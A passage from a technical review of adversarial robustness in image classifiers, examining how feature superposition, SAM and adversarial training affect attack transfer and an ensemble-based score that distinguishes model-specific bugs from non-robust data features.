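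In Stevinson and colleagues' task, each class has its own group of inputs, which are mostly zero and otherwise between 0 and 1. The correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into m numbers, then uses them to compute scores for k classes, where m is smaller than k. The networks were more than 95% accurate. Since the labelling rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct class after each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction but not the correct class.

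The perturbation of a given overall length that most increases the score of a target class t relative to the source class s is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

The matrix W_e compresses the inputs, and w_s and w_t are the directions the network uses to identify the two classes. Each input changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_t − w_s.

For example, suppose there are four classes, A to D, with one input each, and the network stores only the two numbers A − C and B − D. The first number is the score for A, and its negative is the score for C. The second number gives the scores for B and D in the same way. The directions w_A, w_B, w_C and w_D are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). For an attack from A to B, the difference w_B − w_A is (−1, 1), and its overlaps with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1. The best attack therefore lowers A and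 D and raises B and C, all by the same amount.

If the inputs are (0.60, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10), the network stores 0.50 and 0.30 and correctly answers A. Changing each input by 0.06 can give (0.54, 0.46, 0.16, 0.04). The network then stores 0.38 and 0.42 and answers B, although A is still the largest input. An attacker who changed only A and B would have to move each by more than 0.10, and B would then be the largest input. The adversarial example exists only because C and D interfere with the comparison.

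Other networks could pair the classes differently. The table gives the effect of the same perturbation on each of the three possible pairings.

| Numbers stored | Before the attack | After the attack | Answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − C and B − D | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.38 and 0.42 | B |
| A − D and B − C | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.50 and 0.30 | A |
| A − B and C − D | 0.20 and 0.00 | 0.08 and 0.12 | C |

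An ensemble of networks with the second pairing would give a score of exactly 0, even though half of the perturbation's squared length consists of lowering A and raising B, which is real evidence for B. The interference in the second pairing cancels this evidence. A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a perturbation changed no data features.

### How correlations make attacks transfer

The pairing a network learns depends on which inputs tend to be active together, because training keeps those inputs from interfering with each other. If A often occurs with B, and C with D, then pairing A with B and C with D works badly, which leaves the other two pairings. If A rarely occurs with C, and B rarely occurs with D, then pairing A with C and B with D is clearly the best option, and networks should learn it from any random seed.

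Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea by training ten networks under each of three conditions and comparing all 45 pairs of networks within each condition. In the first condition, all inputs were independent. In the second, each input in one class had a partner in another class that became active with it. In the third, the classes formed a circle and neighbouring classes tended to be active together. To compare two networks' arrangements, they computed the overlaps between all pairs of class directions in each network and correlated the two sets of overlaps.

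| Inputs | Similarity of arrangements (six classes, two dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% ± 5 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% ± 18 |
| Correlated around a circle | 0.92 | 98% ± 11 |

The networks all had the same design, so the large differences in transfer came from the data. Similar arrangements lead to the same attack because, provably, when one network's directions are a rotated or mirrored version of another's, all the overlaps are the same, and so is the best perturbation.

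PGD found perturbations close to those the formula predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten and 0.92 for 90 classes in thirty. Random directions scored about 0. This match is weaker evidence for interference than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which PGD should follow whether or not features overlap. Two attacks that don't use the network's gradient also agreed with the formula for 90 classes, though less closely, with cosine similarities of 0.79 and 0.55.

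Removing the overlap is a better test of the cause. When networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned directions at right angles to each other, and the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. Ordinary mistakes also lower accuracy under attack, so it can be below 100% even without adversarial examples. The researchers also forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

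### Whether shared interference is a feature of the data

An ensemble trained on the circular data would probably give these perturbations high scores, which under Crawford and colleagues' assumption would mean the attacker had manipulated data features. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the transfer to the networks' shared way of encoding the data. In the example, input C doesn't affect whether A or B is larger. A network with four dimensions could compare A with B directly and ignore C, but a compressed network can't, and networks trained from different seeds all compress the data in the same way.

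One could reply, largely correctly, that the correlations responsible for this are themselves in the data. If A and C rarely occur together, a high value of C makes the label A less likely, and likewise a high value of D makes the label B less likely. So all four changes in the attack move an input toward values that are associated with B rather than A across the data. If a data feature is anything that correlates with the label, the high score is correct.

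But this doesn't show that the data force a model to be vulnerable. Once A and B are known, C adds nothing to the choice between them, and a network relies on it only because it lacks space. The best check would be to train uncompressed networks on the circular data and test them with the same perturbations. If they didn't respond, compression would be the cause of the sensitivity to the correlation, even though the correlation itself is in the data.

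Training can have a similar effect even when a network has enough capacity to be robust. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, analysed data that form k well-separated clusters in d dimensions, with each cluster belonging to one of two classes. A network with one unit per cluster can classify the data accurately and withstand any change shorter than √d/8. But they proved that gradient-based training of two-layer networks, if it fits the training data, leads to networks that can be fooled by a change of length at most of the order of √(d/k). This is much shorter than √d/8 when there are many clusters. These networks respond to the directions of all the clusters, so the effects of small shifts along each direction add up, as they did for the 900 weak inputs.

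The same perturbation, apart from its sign, works on nearly all inputs and on every network that this training could produce, so an ensemble would respond strongly to it. The perturbation's direction also predicts the label with high probability, so it too counts as a data feature, although an accurate network could be much less sensitive to it. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved for similar data that gradient descent makes each unit average the cluster directions. It also proved that training a network to identify the individual clusters, not just the two classes, makes it robust.

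These results complicate the idea that better training can remove the flaws of single models but can't remove vulnerabilities that come from predictive patterns. A high score suggests that retraining from another seed won't help, but a wider layer or more detailed labels might. Adding wider networks to the ensemble could show whether width helps, provided they're as accurate as the originals.

### Tests on image classifiers

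Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same interference in real image classifiers. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers and trained five networks at each layer width. If interference shapes attacks, a perturbation that makes a network classify a truck as a car should also change the scores for unrelated classes, such as horse and ship, in a pattern that can be calculated from the final layer's weights. They correlated the predicted score changes with the actual ones, leaving out the source and target classes.

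With a perturbation budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 for a layer with two dimensions and 0.16 for one with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 for 20 dimensions and 0.34 for 100. The narrowest CIFAR-10 transformers were only 58.7% accurate, but ResNet-50 networks showed the same trend with at least 94% accuracy. Strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, had a similar effect without any narrow layer. It reduced the network's effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

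The pattern of overlaps was also similar from seed to seed, with a correlation of 0.99 for two dimensions and 0.80 for ten on CIFAR-10. The explanation of transfer requires this similarity, but Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in the synthetic task. The similarity disappeared when they started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied between runs. The researchers suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 share an arrangement because the same classes are hard for them to distinguish.

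The strongest reason for caution comes from Stevinson and colleagues' own control experiment. As the layer widened from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. They cite this to show that the vulnerability doesn't simply reflect a lack of capacity. But it also means that removing most of the overlap in the final layer hardly made the networks more robust, in sharp contrast to the synthetic task. The remaining vulnerability may come from superposition in earlier layers or from something else.

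They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training can increase the number of features a network represents while making it more robust, so more superposition doesn't always mean more vulnerability.

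### Expected ensemble readings

The table assumes an ensemble that differs from the attacked model only in its random seeds, except where it says otherwise.

| Task | Cause of the vulnerability | Expected score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white images | Fitting wrong labels | Unknown; high if the flaw recurs across seeds | No transfer measured |
| Altered digits, attack on a quadratic model | A predictive product of two pixels | High | Inferred |
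| The same attack, ensemble of linear models | The same product, which linear models can't use | Low, wrongly suggesting a bug | Failure to transfer observed; score inferred |
| Compressed classes, independent inputs | Interference that varies with the seed | Low | 5% transfer measured; score inferred |
| Compressed classes, paired inputs | Interference that is partly shared | Intermediate | 33% transfer measured; score inferred |
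| Compressed classes, circular correlations | Interference that nearly all seeds share | High | 98% transfer measured; score inferred |
| Separate clusters | Training that combines all the cluster directions | High | Transfer proved for two-layer networks; score inferred |

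## What the score reports about attacks and training methods

Crawford and colleagues also applied the score to ordinary PGD attacks against image classifiers, where nobody knows in advance what a perturbation exploits. They attacked ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and compared several training methods. No later study appears to have used the score, so all the scores below come from their paper.

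Low scores were common at small perturbation budgets and almost disappeared at large ones. Crawford and colleagues conclude that weak attacks tend to exploit adversarial bugs, while attacks with a large enough budget mainly exploit non-robust features. Their figures would also fit an attack that exploits the same mixture of bugs and non-robust features at every budget. The comparisons between training methods are more informative.

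### Attacks on an ordinary network

The table gives the survey's results for CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the network still classified correctly. The next three columns cover successful attacks only. The last column estimates low-scoring attacks as a share of all images, which is the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.05 multiplied by the network's error rate under attack.

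| Budget (CIFAR-10, ordinary training) | Accuracy under attack | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 | Below 0.05, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% | 17% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% | 31% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

As the attack budget grows, the share of successful attacks with low scores falls steadily, but low-scoring attacks as a share of all images first rise from 17% to 31%. At 1/255, 51.4% of successful attacks had low scores, but the attack fooled the network on only a third of the images. Tripling the budget produced many more low-scoring attacks, but the number of high-scoring ones increased by even more.

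These estimates are rough because the network misclassified 5.9% of the images before any attack, and accuracy under attack counts those as failures too. If the survey included none of them, the first two estimates would still rise, from 14% to 29%.

### Why low scores disappear at large budgets

Raising the budget from 3/255 to 8/255 can't remove a bug, because every perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The 31% of images that had a low-scoring perturbation at 3/255 still have one at 8/255. Nakkiran's non-transferring attack also fooled its network on 98.6% of images at 8/255. The 0.1% in the table therefore describes the perturbations that PGD returned, not all those that exist.

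Crawford and colleagues attribute this to gradient-based attacks favouring data features, because predictive patterns influence the loss most during training. But standard PGD also keeps making the target class more probable for all 100 steps, even after the prediction changes, and it can use the whole budget on an image that needed only a fraction of it.

In the linear model with a shared and a private direction, raising the budget is enough to make low scores disappear, even though the perturbation has the same direction at every budget. The score computed from divergences rises above 0.05 when the budget is about 2.5 times the minimum that fools the attacked model. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 3/255 was enough to fool the model on 96.3% of images, so 8/255 is at least 2.7 times what those images required. The linear model therefore predicts that hardly any attack will score below 0.05 at 8/255.

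The example's proportions were only illustrative, so this agreement doesn't prove that the direction stays the same in real networks. One could test for a switch to non-robust features by shrinking each 8/255 perturbation, keeping its direction, until it barely fools the attacked network, and then recomputing the score. If the score dropped to the same image's score at a small budget, the extra length would explain the original high score. If it stayed high, the larger budget would have led PGD to a different kind of perturbation.

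### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training for the CIFAR-10 network used PGD perturbations of up to 8/255. Attacks needed larger budgets to fool this network, and they still produced low scores at budgets where attacks on the ordinary network no longer did.

| Budget (CIFAR-10, adversarial training) | Accuracy under attack | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 | Below 0.05, of all images |
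|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% | 10% |
| 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 16% |
| 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2% |

Crawford and colleagues credit adversarially trained models with "a striking resilience to adversarial bugs", at least at small budgets. The estimates at 5/255 support this, with low-scoring attacks on 6% of all images for the adversarially trained network and 10% for the ordinary one. At 8/255 they seem to show the opposite, with 10% and 0.1% respectively. The adversarially trained network misclassified 12.2% of images before any attack, but these errors can't account for the difference, because leaving them out would lower its 10% only to about 7%.

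However, a budget of 8/255 is far more than is needed to fool the ordinary network, and barely enough to fool the adversarially trained one on many images. It is fairer to compare budgets at which the attacks succeed about equally often. The ordinary network was wrong on 33.5% of images at 1/255, and the adversarially trained one on 38.4% at 8/255. At these budgets, 51.4% of successful attacks on the ordinary network scored below 0.05, compared with 26.1% for the adversarially trained one. When the budgets were raised to 3/255 for the ordinary network and 32/255 for the adversarially trained one, nearly every attack succeeded, and the figures were 32.3% and 2.3%. Adversarial training therefore does seem to reduce the part of a perturbation that works on only one network.

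Some of the difference could still come from the ensembles, because each network's attacks were scored by an ensemble trained the same way as that network. Scoring both sets of perturbations with both ensembles would show how much.

On SVHN, adversarial training had a clearer effect.

| Training (SVHN) | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 | Below 0.05, of all images |
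|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 47.7% | 0.4% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 12% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 17.5% | 0.2% | 13.6% | 21.5% | 11% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary | 16/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 82.1% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 63.2% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 1% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 15.9% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 3% |
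| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

At 5/255, low-scoring attacks affected about 11% of all images for the ordinary network and 1% for the adversarially trained one. The 0.6% figure for the ordinary network at 8/255 may be a misprint, because the share below 0.05 fell to less than a twentieth of its previous value while the share below 0.10 only halved. The comparison between the networks at 8/255 is therefore unreliable.

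Even at 3/255, almost no successful attacks on the ordinary SVHN network scored below 0.01, compared with 14.3% on CIFAR-10. SVHN networks therefore seem to have hardly any bugs under the strictest cut-off, but bugs seem common under the 0.05 cut-off. The difference between the datasets has several possible causes, because the SVHN networks were smaller and were trained for 20 epochs instead of 200, with different augmentations.

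### Two explanations for the effect of SAM

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes the weights during training, whereas adversarial training changes the inputs. Its objective is

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert e\rVert\le r} L(w+e;\,x,y)\Big],$$

where w is the network's weights, e is a change to them and r is the largest change considered. At each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance r in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the original weights.

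SAM was designed to improve accuracy on clean images, but it also makes networks somewhat more robust. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network. Accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 37.9% with ordinary training to 56.4% with SAM, while clean accuracy stayed about the same (94.5% and 94.7%). Adversarial training reached 81.8% under the same attack but lowered clean accuracy to 84.5%.

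Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to SAM making a network rely more on robust features. Their intuition comes from a single layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input by δ changes the layer's output by Wδ, and changing the weights by D changes the output by Dx. Later layers that learn to tolerate one kind of change may also tolerate the other.

They support this with a proof for the artificial task that has one strong input and n weak ones. Suppose the strong input is right with probability p and each weak input has mean ηy. They measure reliance on the strong input by dividing its weight by the sum of the weak inputs' weights:

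$$R_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta},\qquad R_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n(\eta-\varepsilon)},\qquad R_{\text{SAM}}\approx R_{\text{ordinary}}\Big(1+\tfrac23 r^2\Big).$$

With the earlier numbers (p = 0.95, n = 900 and η = 0.1), ordinary training gives a ratio of 0.016. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.05 doubles it. SAM with r = 0.05 raises it by less than 0.2%. By this formula, r would have to be about 1.2 to double the ratio, which is outside the range of small changes that the approximation covers. So the proof shows that SAM improves the ratio, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't directly extend to networks with many layers.

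Accuracy under attack can't settle the matter, because it would rise whether SAM made the features more robust or merely removed bugs. Crawford and colleagues used the ensemble score to distinguish these explanations, and they argue for the removal of bugs. SAM-trained networks had far fewer low-scoring attacks:

| Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack, SAM | Below 0.01, SAM | Below 0.05, SAM | Below 0.10, SAM | Below 0.05, ordinary |
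|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 79.1% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 16.2% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| SVHN | 3/255 | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 22.3% |
| SVHN | 5/255 | 29.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 13.6% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

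Converting the CIFAR-10 figures to shares of all images shows what happened to the images on which low-scoring attacks had succeeded.

| Budget | Training | Wrong, score below 0.05 | Wrong, higher score | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Ordinary | 17% | 16% | 67% |
| 1/255 | SAM | 2% | 19% | 79% |
| 3/255 | Ordinary | 31% | 65% | 4% |
| 3/255 | SAM | 7% | 85% | 8% |

At 1/255, low-scoring attacks fell by about 15 percentage points and accuracy rose by about 13. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from images on which low-scoring attacks had worked. At 3/255, low-scoring attacks fell by 24 points, but accuracy rose by only 4. Most of the images on which low-scoring attacks no longer worked were still vulnerable to perturbations that also affected the other networks.

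The linear model can reproduce this pattern if SAM shortens the private part of each network's gradient and leaves the shared part unchanged. If the private part shrinks from length 2 to 1, the attacked network's gradient shrinks from √5 to √2, so an attacker needs about 1.6 times the budget to fool it. The perturbation also points more in the shared direction, and the score of the weakest successful attack rises from 0.005 to about 0.05. An attacker who moved only along the shared direction would need the same budget as before. SAM would therefore protect against small perturbations without making any data feature more robust.

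### The budget needed to change data features

Crawford and colleagues tested this last prediction by estimating the smallest perturbation that changes data features enough to fool a network. They adapted a minimum-perturbation attack so that it followed the gradient of the four-network ensemble but succeeded only when it fooled the fifth network. Because the attack didn't use the fifth network's gradient, it couldn't target weaknesses specific to that network and had to rely on what the networks shared.

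| Images | Training | Largest change to any value | Overall length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.013 ± 0.006 | 0.38 ± 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM | 0.013 ± 0.006 | 0.38 ± 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.051 ± 0.024 | 1.61 ± 0.81 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.021 ± 0.013 | 0.65 ± 0.44 |
| SVHN | SAM | 0.019 ± 0.011 | 0.59 ± 0.41 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 0.045 ± 0.024 | 1.03 ± 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation was 0.013, or about 3.3/255, with both ordinary training and SAM. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051, or about 13/255. The match between SAM and ordinary training is the best evidence against the explanation by Zhang and colleagues, because a network that relied on more robust features should have required a larger perturbation. The 3.3/255 average also explains why SAM's advantage is mostly gone by 3/255, since an attacker can fool many networks through shared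 patterns alone at about that size.

SAM could still have improved feature robustness slightly without the score showing it. The average gradient of four networks retains some of their private parts, which waste part of the perturbation. In the linear model, four private parts of length 2 average to a vector of length 1, the same length as the shared part, so the attack needs 1.41 times the budget of one that uses only the shared part. If SAM halved the private parts, the attack would need 1.12 times that budget, and the measured minimum should fall by about a fifth. It didn't fall on CIFAR-10, so a modest gain in feature robustness may have offset the expected drop. Any such gain would be small compared with the fourfold increase from adversarial training.

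A flaw common to all five SAM-trained networks would also lower the minimum, just as a fragile feature would.

### Whether a fixed set of target networks gives the same answer

SAM may also change the ensemble that does the scoring. Somepalli and colleagues found that SAM makes separately trained ResNet-18 networks agree more often, even without an attack. The networks may have fewer quirks, as Crawford and colleagues' account implies, or SAM may lead them to the same quirks.

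Transfer experiments avoid this problem if the target networks stay the same while the attacked network's training changes. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) did this in *Going Further*. Attacks made on SAM-trained networks transferred up to 28.8 percentage points better than attacks made on networks whose ordinary training had stopped at the best point for transfer. Because the targets were the same, more responsive targets can't explain the improvement, so the perturbations must have contained more of what different networks respond to.

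Gubri and colleagues also doubt that robust features explain why attacks transfer better from some networks. Attacks on an ordinary network transfer best when the network is partway through training. Earlier researchers explained this by supposing that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. If so, attacks on a network trained on mostly non-robust features should keep transferring better as training continues. Instead, their transfer rose and then declined, as it did for a network trained on mostly robust features.

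They found that transfer peaked just after each reduction in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), when the sharpness of the loss around the weights also fell abruptly. As training continued, sharpness slowly rose and transfer declined. They suggest that ordinary training eventually settles into deep, narrow holes in the loss surface, where a network learns things too specific to itself. SAM avoids such holes. This explanation closely resembles the idea that SAM shortens the private part, although their experiment on robust and non-robust data concerned early stopping, not SAM.

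### Sharpness around perturbed images

To look for the mechanism, Crawford and colleagues plotted how the loss changed as they moved individual images by varying amounts along two random directions. They used the loss on the true label for clean images and the loss on the attack's target for perturbed images. In their examples, the loss around a low-scoring perturbation had a sharp minimum, so small random changes quickly made the target class less likely. The loss surface around a high-scoring perturbation curved about as much as that around a clean image.

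This fits the earlier finding that non-transferring perturbations rarely survive the training augmentations. It also shows something the linear model leaves out, because a linear score has no curvature and random changes would hardly affect it. But these plots are examples and don't measure sharpness across the whole set of attacks.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) generated perturbations for 100 images on two attacked networks and tested them on five. All the perturbations fooled the network they were made for, but those in flatter regions of the loss transferred much better. This result supports a link between sharpness and dependence on one network, and it doesn't rely on the ensemble score.

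The link to SAM is less secure because the plots describe changes to the image, while SAM flattens the loss with respect to the weights. Gubri and colleagues found that SAM works best in combination with an attack that seeks flat regions of the input space, which they take as a sign that the two act on different factors. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives an example in which a robustness guarantee derived from flatness in the weights underestimated the actual rise in loss more than 210-fold. The plots and the effect of SAM are each consistent with bugs lying in sharp regions, but a flatter loss with respect to the weights doesn't guarantee a flatter loss around images.

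### How robust datasets are made

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain mainly robust features. If ordinary training on it produced a robust network, that would show vulnerability comes from the data and not only from the training method.

To make each new image, they took a training image x and an adversarially trained network. Let g(x) be the activations in the network's last layer before the class scores. They started from another training image, chosen without regard to the label of x, and used gradient descent on its pixels to minimise

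$$\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The resulting image x_r has nearly the same activations as x and receives the label of x. Since the starting image was unrelated to that label, any pattern left over from it shouldn't help predict the label. This assumes that the optimisation doesn't alter useful features that the robust network ignores.

Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on these images gave good accuracy both on clean test images and under attack. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a much weaker effect, with most of the robustness lost. Their network was 84.5% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under attack at 3/255, its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

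### Competing explanations for the lost robustness

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) argue in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* that much of the apparent robustness is an illusion. They trained four kinds of network on a robust version of CIFAR-10 and attacked them at 8/255, first with PGD and then with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, some of which don't use gradients.

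| Network trained on the robust dataset | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 59.2% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet | 51.6% | 25.6% | 0.02% |
| VGG11 | 61.6% | 34.6% | 0.4% |
| ResNet20 | 66.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

They traced the difference to overconfidence. On images that a network classified correctly, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero during training, so PGD had no useful direction to follow, but other attacks still found perturbations that worked. On misclassified images, the loss and its gradient grew.

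*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* points out that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation. Without it, a network trained on a robust dataset reached 4.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 12.8% when random flips, crops and colour changes were used. Since 12.8% is still low, the paper concludes that robust features in the data are not enough and that robustness also requires protection against weaknesses in the model. Adversarial bugs are an obvious candidate for such a weakness, since a robust dataset might remove non-robust features but leave a network exposed to bugs.

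Crawford and colleagues used the score to test that idea. If bugs were responsible, most successful attacks on the new network should score low at budgets where its robustness has collapsed.

| Images | Budget | Accuracy, robust dataset | Accuracy, adversarial training | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 42.2% | 83.2% | 8.3% | 27.8% | 40.3% |
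| CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 9.3% | 78.8% | 7.7% | 22.6% | 30.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2.0% | 61.6% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| SVHN | 3/255 | 66.3% | Not reported | 2.2% | 16.4% | 31.9% |
| SVHN | 5/255 | 37.5% | 82.1% | 1.5% | 12.6% | 22.9% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 12.7% | 63.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 1.6% | 15.9% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The last three columns describe attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, only 6.4% of successful attacks on this network scored below 0.05. A large budget alone can produce high scores, so the 5/255 row is a better test. In that row, low-scoring attacks affected about 21% of all images, compared with 6% for the adversarially trained network. The difference of about 14 points is a fifth of the 69.5-point gap in accuracy. Most of the gap therefore comes from attacks that also affected the other networks in the ensemble.

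Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features have returned. As a further check, they repeated the construction using the new network instead of the adversarially trained one. Images in the original robust dataset look like the classes on their labels. Those in the second-generation dataset mostly look like their starting images, with no visible trace of the labelled class, as happens when an ordinary network guides the construction. Changes that don't look like a cat can therefore make the new network represent an image as it would a cat, which suggests that it relies on patterns closer to an ordinary network's.

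Their explanation is that the robust features of an adversarially trained network can consist of many useful but fragile features. The dataset preserves these components, but ordinary training doesn't push a network to combine them in the robust way. They argue that the data don't determine a unique set of features, because features also depend on how a network processes its input. This is close to the conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that data alone can't make a network robust. The disagreement is about whether robust features leave another weakness undefended or ordinary training fails to learn the robust features at all.

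The overconfidence that Tsilivis and colleagues describe can have little effect at 8/255, where PGD already reduced the accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 2.0%. It could matter at 3/255, where the 42.2% of images still classified correctly may include some that a different attack would fool. The survey contains only perturbations that PGD found, so its scores might not represent those of the perturbations PGD missed.

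A more serious problem is that the ensemble's members were presumably trained on the same robust dataset as the attacked network. That dataset was made by optimising pixels against a single adversarially trained network, which may have left artefacts that predict the labels in the dataset but not in natural photographs. All five networks could learn these artefacts, and an attack that used them would score high without changing any feature of natural images. Scoring the same perturbations with an ensemble trained on the original CIFAR-10 images would distinguish such attacks from those that do change natural features, as would a retraining test on clean photographs.

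## What the score says about features inside a model

Crawford and colleagues use the ensemble score to describe what networks have learned. They conclude, for example, that a network trained on a robust dataset goes back to relying on non-robust features. But they calculate the score from output probabilities alone, whereas researchers who study the inside of networks usually use "feature" to mean a unit or a direction in a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes for an image). A pattern in the data may correspond to such a direction, but outputs can't show which direction it is or whether separately trained networks share it.

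### What counts as a non-robust feature

Even for patterns in the data, the definition is disputed. Nakkiran objects that it gives every distribution non-robust features, namely the fragile counterparts of robust features mentioned earlier. For example, suppose that f is a robust feature of digital photographs whose pixel values are all multiples of 1/255. Let f′(x) equal f(x) if all the pixel values in x are multiples of 1/255, and −f(x) otherwise. The two functions are identical on the photographs, so f′ is exactly as useful as f, but changing one pixel by 0.001 reverses the sign of f′. The definition therefore counts f′ as a non-robust feature, though few people would conclude that the photographs contain a fragile pattern.

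The term "data feature" doesn't exclude f′, which correlates with the label across the whole distribution. But ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a network that computes f′, so an ensemble would not respond to the change. In effect, the score adds to the definition a requirement that separately trained networks react to the pattern.

Goh found a less artificial problem. Take a robust, useful feature r and a fragile feature n that is pure noise, each with variance 1 and uncorrelated with the other. Mixing them gives

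$$f_{mix}=\frac{\alpha\,r+(1-\alpha)\,n}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}}.$$

For example, let r be the strong input from the artificial task, with a correlation of 0.90 with the label. Let n be the average of 100 extra inputs of pure noise, each with standard deviation 1, rescaled to variance 1. An attacker who moves every input by 0.2 can shift r by 0.2 and n by 2. With α = 4/7, the mixture is 0.8r + 0.6n. Its correlation with the label is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 on clean data and 0.72 − 0.16 − 1.20 = −0.64 under attack. The mixture therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although all its usefulness comes from r, which is robust, and nearly all its fragility comes from the noise in n.

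Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their framework allows this case, but replied that the D_det experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results. An attack on the mixture reverses only the noise, so a new network trained on D_det would associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on clean images. The actual network reached 43.7% accuracy. This is a good answer for the perturbations in D_det as a group, but it doesn't provide a better definition. Goh calls finding one an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that it is important.

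The score works better than the definition for the mixture. If each network gives the noise inputs its own random weights, as it does with the dead inputs, the score will be low, which correctly indicates a bug. But the score could still be high if networks trained on the same images all learned the same chance correlations between the noise and the labels.

### Fragile parts of robust patterns

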